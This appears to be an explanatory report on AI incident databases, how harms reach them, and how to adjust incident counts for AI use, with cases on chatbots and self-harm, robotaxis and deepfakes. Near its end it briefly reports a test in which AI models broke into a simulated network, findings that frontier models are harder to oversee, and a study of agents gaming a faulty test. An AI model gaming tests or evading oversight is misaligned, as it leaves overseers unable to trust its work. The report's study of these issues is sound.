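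A shortage of grantmakers probably explains part of this. The hiring review cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world decide on AI safety grants. If they handle $1.85 billion a year, each is responsible for about $30 million to $60 million. A $30,000 grant can take nearly as long to assess as a much larger one, so small projects easily lose out. Coefficient Giving has responded by hiring and by letting fewer people approve each grant. It also argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to recruit and expand before they can use larger sums.

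Michael Dickens, who surveyed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, sees a shortage of work on putting safety proposals into practice, such as drafting laws and briefing politicians. His quick estimate is that this work receives less than a tenth as much money as research. His argument also depends partly on his belief that transformative AI may be only a few years away. If he is right, some of the next researchers to join the field would do more good by getting existing findings adopted.

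## What do AI incident databases record?

Counts of AI incidents help show how much harm AI systems have already caused. The most widely quoted totals, 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field. They come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a nonprofit compiles mainly from news reports. The totals therefore cover only harms that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and wrote about, and that an editor then added to the database.

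### From a harm to a database entry

Police in Maryland wrongfully arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly after relying on a lead from facial recognition software. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists her case as Incident 1476, one of 148 entries that the AI Incident Database (AIID) added between May and July 2026. The case was added nearly five years after the arrest, and it had gone through four stages at which it could have dropped out.

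In the first stage, someone has to notice the harm. An innocent person who is arrested knows that the arrest was a mistake, but many harms look like ordinary bad luck. A tenant who pays too much rent because landlords use the same pricing software may never suspect anything is wrong.

Next, someone has to attribute the harm to AI. A suspect can't tell from her arrest that software suggested her name, so she depends on a lawyer, a court or the police to reveal it. Fraud is even harder to attribute, because the people who know which tools were used are the criminals. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023. Because the AIID accepts allegations, it may also include incidents that had little to do with AI.

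The third stage is reporting. Journalists cover only some of the cases they could. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that databases built on news overrepresent sudden, dramatic events described in English and underrepresent slow or widely spread harms.

The last stage is capture, when a published report enters a database. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that people don't submit every incident that journalists cover.

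If half of the remaining harms passed each of the four stages, only one in sixteen would reach a database. The real fractions are unknown and differ greatly between kinds of harm, as two cases illustrate. In the first, Incident 1583, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly caught fire in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 after driving over a firework. In the second, which is hypothetical, a hiring program wrongly rejects a job applicant.

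| Stage | Robotaxi fire | Rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone nearby can see it | She gets a polite email and assumes that someone else was better |
| Attribution | The car has no human driver | She doesn't know that software read her application |
| Reporting | A burning robotaxi makes a good news story | One rejection is not news |
| Capture | The AIID had an entry within four weeks | There is no article to submit |

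A job applicant is most likely to appear in an incident database as part of a group. Incident 1575, for example, is a single entry for all the applicants whom Eightfold AI's hiring tools allegedly scored in secret for employers.

### Editors and automated monitoring

The AI Incident Database takes submissions through a public web form, and its editors decide which to accept. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, each of which had between one and 58 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, but a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors, so the database's contents depend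 a good deal on what a few people look for.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which draws on news articles and needs no submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then process the individual articles, and if most of them point to a different label, the event takes that label. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge it with any of them.

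The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of people's rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The definition of a hazard is broad. On 1 December 2026, the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion of asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

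AIM also does not reliably separate one event from another. That same day it had one entry on a cyberattack against the Canadian government, and another that combined that attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. A death, the family's lawsuit and the settlement could therefore count as three incidents in AIM, while the AIID would normally record them as one.

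| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Editors who review submissions | Language models that read a news feed |
| Age of the news | Any age | The first few days of coverage |
| What counts | Alleged harm and near harm | Harm and, under a separate label, possible future harm |
| Size | ID numbers up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 | About 19,500 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026 |
| Main weaknesses | Slow, and skewed towards prominent cases in English-language media | Duplicates, forecasts and product announcements |

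AIM has the larger total, but it can contain fewer individual cases on a given subject. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, they found 77 matches in AIM and 12 in the AIID. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only three individual cases remained from AIM. Six of the AIID's 12 matches were individual cases, and the others were safety tests or general warnings.

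Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the United States in 2025, based on OpenAI's figures for how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Most of the conversations probably had no consequence that would have made the news. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the databases contain almost none of these conversations.

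In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned and merged the records of the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository, which also relies on public reports, in September 2026. They checked whether each AIM record described actual harm to which AI had contributed, then combined records of the same event. The merged dataset contains 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in AIM, which listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards that month.

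### Sorting incidents by risk and severity

The AIID lists robotaxi crashes, fake celebrity videos and invented legal citations together. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort these entries by type of risk, cause and severity, so that users can see which kinds of incident are becoming more common. Booth used the tracker to report that incidents involving malicious use of AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while those involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

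MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how far users can trust its classifications. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, then settled their disagreements. The team compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed ones.

The two people often disagreed about severity. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other, but the two people's agreement was low, so this mostly shows that severity is hard for both people and models to judge from news reports.

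The models had the most trouble with the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level in all five classification schemes after the team rewrote its instructions. But the team wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. With ten incidents, one changed answer can also move a score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study that will set aside some incidents for testing.

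The tracker is therefore more useful for seeing which kinds of risk make up the database than for judging whether incidents are becoming more severe. Better sorting also can't recover incidents missing from the AIID.

### When an incident counts

Both databases show a sharp rise. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. AIM reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. AIM's list has since grown from about 17,000 entries in mid-September, according to OECD, to about 19,500 on 1 December, or about 1,000 a month. That rate includes hazards, so it isn't comparable with the January peak, which covers only incidents.

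The AIID records both when the harm happened (the event date) and when an editor added the incident to the database (the entry date). Yearly totals by event date keep changing after the year ends because editors are still adding incidents from that year. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, only 56 have an event date in those three months.

| When the event happened | Entries added in May–July 2026 |
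|---|---|
| May–July 2026 | 56 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020–2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

The 41 entries for 2025 would raise that year's total from 362 to 403. TechRound had reported only 346. Four of the new entries are for 2024, which would bring that year's total to 237. Growth from 2024 to 2025 would then be 70% instead of 55%, only because the editors have worked through more of the incidents from those years. The most recent year in such a series is nearly always the least complete.

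Counting incidents by entry date avoids this problem, because the number of entries added in a given month doesn't change later. The ID numbers in Atherton's quarterly roundups provide counts by entry date.

| Period of entry | New IDs | Roundup |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | Atherton, November 2025 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | Atherton, February 2026 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | Atherton, May 2026 |
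| May–July 2026 | 148 | Atherton, August 2026 |

When an incident enters the database depends on the editors' work as well as on when it happened. Fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through older stories. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and six of those describe events from 2025. The batch also contains groups of older robotaxi and chatbot cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a particular country or company.

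Event dates can be vague too. Two of the new entries are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day that year. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, they could find when the harm began for only 1,036. For the rest, they had to use the date under which the database listed the case. Anyone who quotes an annual total should therefore state which date it uses and when they looked it up. Even a complete count would have to be adjusted for the amount of AI use and press coverage before it could show whether AI had become more or less dangerous.

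### What companies report about themselves

Surveys avoid the last two stages, reporting and capture, by asking organisations directly. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025. The share of organisations that had experienced at least one was 8% in both years, while the AIID's total rose by 55%.

Stanford HAI concludes that incidents increased, because affected organisations reported more of them. The share of these organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. But the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. If we take the middle of each range and count "ten or more" as ten, the average barely rose, from about 4.1 incidents per affected organisation to 4.2.

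The survey and the AIID mostly cover different harms, so their results don't conflict. Scams and impersonation were the largest group among the AIID's 148 new entries, followed by political manipulation. A company is unlikely to record an AI incident of its own when a pensioner loses her savings to a fake video of a prime minister. The survey also excludes China and depends on managers noticing and admitting that something went wrong. It is reasonable evidence that AI failures inside businesses didn't become much more common between the two surveys, but it can't show much about harm to the public.

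Companies seldom publish details of their own incidents. The AIID has invited AI developers and users to respond publicly to its entries, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of new incidents since the scheme began. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with financial filings.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AIID founder McGregor (2026) attributes much of this silence to legal risk. He points out that a lawyer suing a company would want to find a frank written account of how its product hurt someone. The risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it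 as harm.

### Why new laws will add little public data

American airlines have to report accidents to the government. AI had no such requirement, so the AI Incident Database turned to press coverage, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*. A few laws now require such reports for AI, but Mengesha and colleagues expect these laws to add little to the public record.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
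|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use them | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that provide them | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |
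| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same kind of developer | Much the same | State authorities |

None of these laws requires authorities to publish individual reports. In the EU, reports also go to different bodies that have no duty to combine them. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents.

The thresholds exclude most incidents in the databases. A wrongful arrest in Maryland falls outside all four rows of the table. So do nearly all scams, because scammers won't report themselves. The rejected applicant's case might be reported in Europe, where the AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. A company that discovered its software had broken discrimination law might have to tell a national authority, but the applicant and researchers might not hear about it.

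Confidential reports can still be useful. A regulator that receives similar reports from five companies can warn the others. The reports could also show how many serious cases the press misses, if the authorities publish at least the totals.

McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because systems for sharing information about software flaws already exist and companies are less likely to resist. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability" and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over where to set the thresholds.

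## Do rising incident counts show that AI is becoming more dangerous?

A rising count of AI incidents doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the count can also rise when people use AI more or when journalists and editors catch more of what goes wrong. In the few cases where researchers have also estimated AI use, harm has mostly grown more slowly than use, so AI seems to have become safer per use even though total harm still rose.

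### What goes into a count

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. People usually mean this rate when they ask whether a technology is dangerous.

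Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations about medicines in a year and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 in total. If one in 100 of those 1,000 conversations reaches an incident database, the database records ten incidents. If it records 20 the next year, the chatbot may have held twice as many conversations, given dangerous advice twice as often, or attracted twice as much attention from reporters, and the count would be the same in each case.

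The AI Incident Database's published total grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Many combinations of changes in the factors behind that total could multiply to the same 1.55-fold increase.

| Use of AI | Chance of being recorded | Change in harm rate that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Unchanged | Up 55% | None |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Tripled | Unchanged | Down 48% |
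| Tripled | Halved | Up 4% |

Nobody can say which row best describes the database as a whole, because robotaxis, chatbots and fake videos have no common measure of use.

A database that misses most incidents can still measure a trend if the chance of an incident being recorded stays the same. If the AIID recorded 1% of all harm in both years, a 55% rise in the count would still mean a 55% rise in harm. But there are good reasons to think the chance has changed. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. In February 2025 Atherton also wrote that much of the database's initial backlog had been processed by around November 2024, which presumably left more time for new cases in 2025. The AIID's targeted searches, such as those of the Balkan press, also raise the chance that an incident is recorded.

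Entries also differ greatly in scale. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok produced more images in about 15 minutes than the AIID had incident numbers by July 2026.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from the harm rate. They begin with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. Then they estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods and compare how fast each grew. They place the result in one of four categories, or call it "unclassifiable" if the data are too poor.

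| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Their main case is the one that produced the estimate of about 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States in 2025. No company publishes such numbers, so Mengesha and colleagues built them up from other figures:

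1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and roughly 18% of them were American.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up by that share gives the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
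4. OpenAI also tested how often its models responded badly to such conversations. From its results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while relevant conversations tripled, so the harm rate fell by almost half. The trend in incident databases was far more alarming. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AIID, and from eight to 77 in AIM. When a language model estimated how many cases each AIID entry covered, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries about general problems rather than individual cases.

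The estimate depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that other companies' chatbots are like ChatGPT, and it applies the 0.15% from October 2025 to both years. It also applies results from tests on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about self-harm, which probably makes both harm rates too high. Those results come from OpenAI's tests of its own products, and the company published none for models older than GPT-4o, so the estimate uses GPT-4o's score for all of 2024.

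The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the new models respond better, the 2025 rate must be lower than the 2024 rate, because it averages the old models' failure rate with the lower rates of their replacements. An error in the number of users would change both totals but barely affect the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues' own uncertainty calculation supports a more cautious conclusion. They varied the yearly totals at random, assuming that the harm totals could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5. This gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". But they varied harm and exposure independently, even though the harm totals were calculated from the exposure totals. This probably makes the result look less certain than it is.

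Yearly totals also obscure a fall in harm late in 2025. With the same figures, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In between, the weekly number rose to several times that level, then fell when the newer models arrived in August 2025. So if the assumptions hold, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number was back to about its January 2024 level, with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

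An average can hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the well-known suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involved teenagers, who had often exchanged thousands of messages with them. Many teenagers use companion apps, which play a character and are designed to be engaging. OpenAI's tests are weak evidence about those apps, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying them separately.

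### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are easier to study because American law requires companies to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports to the federal road-safety regulator for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly of property damage. They estimated that self-driving cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

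The mileage is the less certain part of this calculation. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's total from the miles announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles by one measure and 68% by another, so they averaged the two resulting estimates. Using only one of the shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, below the 2024 rate either way.

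*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on news reports, against a record that doesn't depend on press interest. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The paper compares these reports month by month with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

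The two records were only weakly related. The AIID listed between zero and four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion", once using the AIID and once using the collision reports. The two sets of phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

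This test slightly underrates the database. In 54% of the months, the AIID had no incident and was labeled "no evidenced occurrence". The California record never received that label, so those months could not match. In the remaining months, about a third of the labels agreed. The AIID series also includes incidents outside California. Even so, nobody could have reconstructed the collision record from the AIID series.

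Incident counts partly reflect press attention. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving incidents in the AIID rose over the same period because the press was now paying attention.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID's incidents by the miles companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024, and found 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would add up to more than one incident per million miles over the four years, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been flat, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The federal crash reports are better evidence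 that self-driving became safer per mile.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the industry can still learn a good deal from the AIID. From the reports, they identified Waymo's arrival and Cruise's expansion and exit. They then assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so a rise in incidents must come from more driving. That assumption is reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but it makes the argument circular, because the incident count was supposed to show whether the cars were becoming more dangerous.

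### Deepfakes

Fake videos and voices have no equivalent of miles driven. Nobody knows how many people make them, and the people who make them for fraud don't report their failures. Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub as a substitute for exposure, giving less weight to older ratings. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict the number of AIID incidents each month from these two series and a smooth curve over time. Their adjusted signal is the gap between the recorded and predicted numbers.

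The raw count of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted signal jumped earlier, in March 2022, and stayed above average for the remaining 43 months of the data. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm rose to a permanently higher level, whereas self-driving incidents rose after well-known crashes and then fell back. They attribute the difference to who controls the technology. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018, but no company can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous users have already copied.

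The deepfake result is less reliable than it sounds. When Abraham and colleagues split the same data into shorter periods, the later part looked quite different.

| Period | Incidents a month | Adjusted signal (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021–December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023–January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February–September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In the last eight months, incidents reached their highest level, but the signal adjusted for exposure returned to normal because the programs had become much more popular. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the measure of exposure had just grown faster than the incidents.

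They varied many settings, such as how quickly old ratings lose weight, and still found a lasting change from low to high. But every version relied on GitHub ratings, which reflect how many programmers like a tool and may have little to do with how many criminals use it. The model's smooth curve also treats steadily accelerating growth as expected, so a harm rate that rose along the curve would not appear in the adjusted signal.

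The small numbers make it even harder to judge whether a countermeasure worked. Abraham and colleagues report that risk fell sharply after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, with a p-value of 0.002. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The AIID was then recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the comparison is based on perhaps two incidents.

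Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the other paper, class deepfake scams as unclassifiable, which is the safer conclusion. More deepfake incidents are being publicly recorded than in 2021, and total harm has very likely grown too, but it is unknown whether the average deepfake tool does more damage than before.

### Incidents and use across the industry

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts the same comparison for the most advanced general-purpose AI as a whole. AI has no equivalent of road deaths per mile, so the paper combines several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of use, each set to 1 in 2023.

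The incident index averages AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, including banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index covers ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level (3.77/19.26).

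Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. With one series missing, the ratio ended at between 11% and 31% of its starting level. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures, most of which had no figures for 2023.

These tests make it unlikely that one odd series produced the fall, but they can't rule out an error that several series share. If the chance of recording an incident had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID incidents have become more underreported as AI failures have become less newsworthy. The company disclosures have the opposite bias, because a company that spends more on detecting misuse finds more of it.

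The incident index also averages very different kinds of data. An AIID entry usually describes alleged harm, a banned account may reflect harm that the company prevented, and a lawsuit contains claims that a plaintiff hopes to prove. Their average has no clear unit. Trout and colleagues call the incident index the weaker of the two and say that three yearly values are too few to establish a trend.

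A narrower comparison, using two figures from the same company, shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and the number of ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The real improvement may be larger, since better detection would raise the moderation figures, but an 80% fall is far from certain.

The lead author and the analysis come from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which benefits if customers think AI is risky enough to insure and insurers think it is safe enough to cover. The other authors, some of whom work for insurers or AI companies, don't necessarily endorse every claim. The company's commercial interest is a reason to check the method, which is fairly easy because the method's weaknesses are described in detail.

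### How people have read the counts

Under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, report that the AIID's yearly total more than doubled, from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025. More harm is documented, as the heading says, but they also read the increase as a sign that the deployment of AI is outpacing the ability to assure its safety. Supporting that conclusion requires a measure of use as well as a count of incidents. If use tripled while incidents rose by 55%, for example, incidents per use fell.

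Williams and Scurrell add that the totals are severe underestimates. They are surely right that there is more harm than the totals show, but this doesn't help establish that harm is growing. Other evidence in the paper better supports their case for outside monitoring. For example, they cite research that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release. This is direct evidence that there is little monitoring, and it would matter just as much if incidents were falling.

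Booth opens the TIME article by stating that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer, then cites the growth in AIID reports. Booth goes on to give the context needed to interpret that growth, including Atherton's remark about media scrutiny and the fact that some kinds of incident became less common. Someone who read only the first paragraph would miss this context.

The most striking case began on 2 February 2026, when Atherton published one of the AIID's regular roundups of new entries, with a section headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The Irish Examiner printed the same text under a more accurate headline, *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale*. TechCentral.ie followed with *Deepfake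 fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026).

The study was a blog post that listed more than a dozen recent examples, such as a fake video of Western Australia's premier promoting an investment scheme. These examples are good evidence that the method exists, is cheap and has been used by criminals in several countries, but they can't show how common it is or how fast it is growing. The claim about industrial scale may well be true, but establishing it would take something like a survey of fraud victims.

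News coverage and incident databases can also add to each other. The AIID collects news stories, newspapers then report on the AIID, and those reports may prompt more coverage and more submissions. This can happen more directly in AIM, where a story about a trend can become another item in the data people use to calculate trends. For example, the AIM entry *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (OECD, 2025) is based on an article about the growth of deepfakes in general.

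### Why a falling rate may not be enough

A lower harm rate per use does not help the people AI still harms. If exposure grows by a factor of g, the rate has to fall to 1/g of its old level to keep total harm constant. Total harm rose with both chatbots and self-driving cars because their harm rates fell by less than this. Relevant chatbot conversations tripled, so the rate had to fall by 67%, but it fell by 44%. Self-driving miles grew 3.3-fold, so the rate had to fall by 70%, but it fell by about 42%.

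The right measure depends on the decision. The rate is more useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, while a health service planning for the number of people in crisis needs the total. For a funder of safety research, a growing total is a reason to think the problem matters, and a falling rate may be a sign that safety work succeeds. The chatbot figures are moderately encouraging about whether safety work succeeds, because the estimated failure rate dropped when OpenAI changed its models. They are weaker evidence that outside researchers are needed, since the company made those changes itself.

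If a robotaxi replaces a human driver who would have crashed more often, its crashes add to the incident count even though it reduces harm overall. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents. Few incident databases could support this, because no one reports crashes that didn't happen.

A rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users who rely on it heavily, and 100 of them come to harm each year. It then gains 2 million casual users, of whom 20 come to harm each year. The rate drops from 100 per million to 40 per million (120 in 3 million), but the heavy users are in as much danger as before. This is a particular concern with industry-wide indices like that of Trout and colleagues, because the new use may be quite different from the old. It matters less when a study counts only one type of conversation.

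### Rare catastrophes

Average rates are a poor guide to the worst cases. Trout and colleagues find that rates are falling but warn that the largest losses appear to be growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a discount. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies. A handful of lawsuits can't establish a trend in severity, but it is plausible that the largest losses are growing because people now trust AI with more important tasks.

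Insurers worry about such cases because a few huge losses can exceed all the others combined. Suppose AI causes 1,000 routine incidents a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion catastrophe, the point at which Trout and colleagues begin to speak of risks to society as a whole. The catastrophe's expected cost is $500 million a year, five times that of the routine incidents, but there is a 97% chance that three years of incident records would include no such catastrophe.

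Those three quiet years would also be poor evidence that the risk was small. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 10%, three years would still pass without one 73% of the time, compared with 97% if the chance were 1%. Such a run is only about 1.3 times as likely under the smaller risk. These figures would be the same even if routine incidents halved over the three years.

Concentration among model suppliers makes the problem worse. Trout and colleagues cite figures showing that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. A fault in one model could therefore cause thousands of failures at once, whereas independent crashes or bad answers tend to average out.

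Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor incidents may precede serious ones. If so, responding quickly when a type of minor incident starts to spread could prevent some disasters. This approach is most promising when the minor and serious incidents share a cause. For example, an AI agent that deletes one company's files could later do the same to many companies. It would help much less with dangers that depend on an ability AI systems have only just acquired, because incidents involving older systems could not have given any warning.

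## What do model tests and security records add to incident reports?

Tests of AI models can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to cause harm, which incident reports can't do. Security records show how fast people find, exploit and fix weaknesses in software. But testers choose the situation, so a test can't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A count of software flaws also partly measures how hard people are looking for them.

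### Testing for attacks that haven't happened

In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a test of whether AI models could break into a well-defended company network on their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated network called Zero Energy, which the institute built without planting a weakness. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no login. Their goal was to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

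OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and some Windows security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the first line of defence. But the institute noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

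*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

A controlled test can also show what causes a behaviour, which news reports seldom can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

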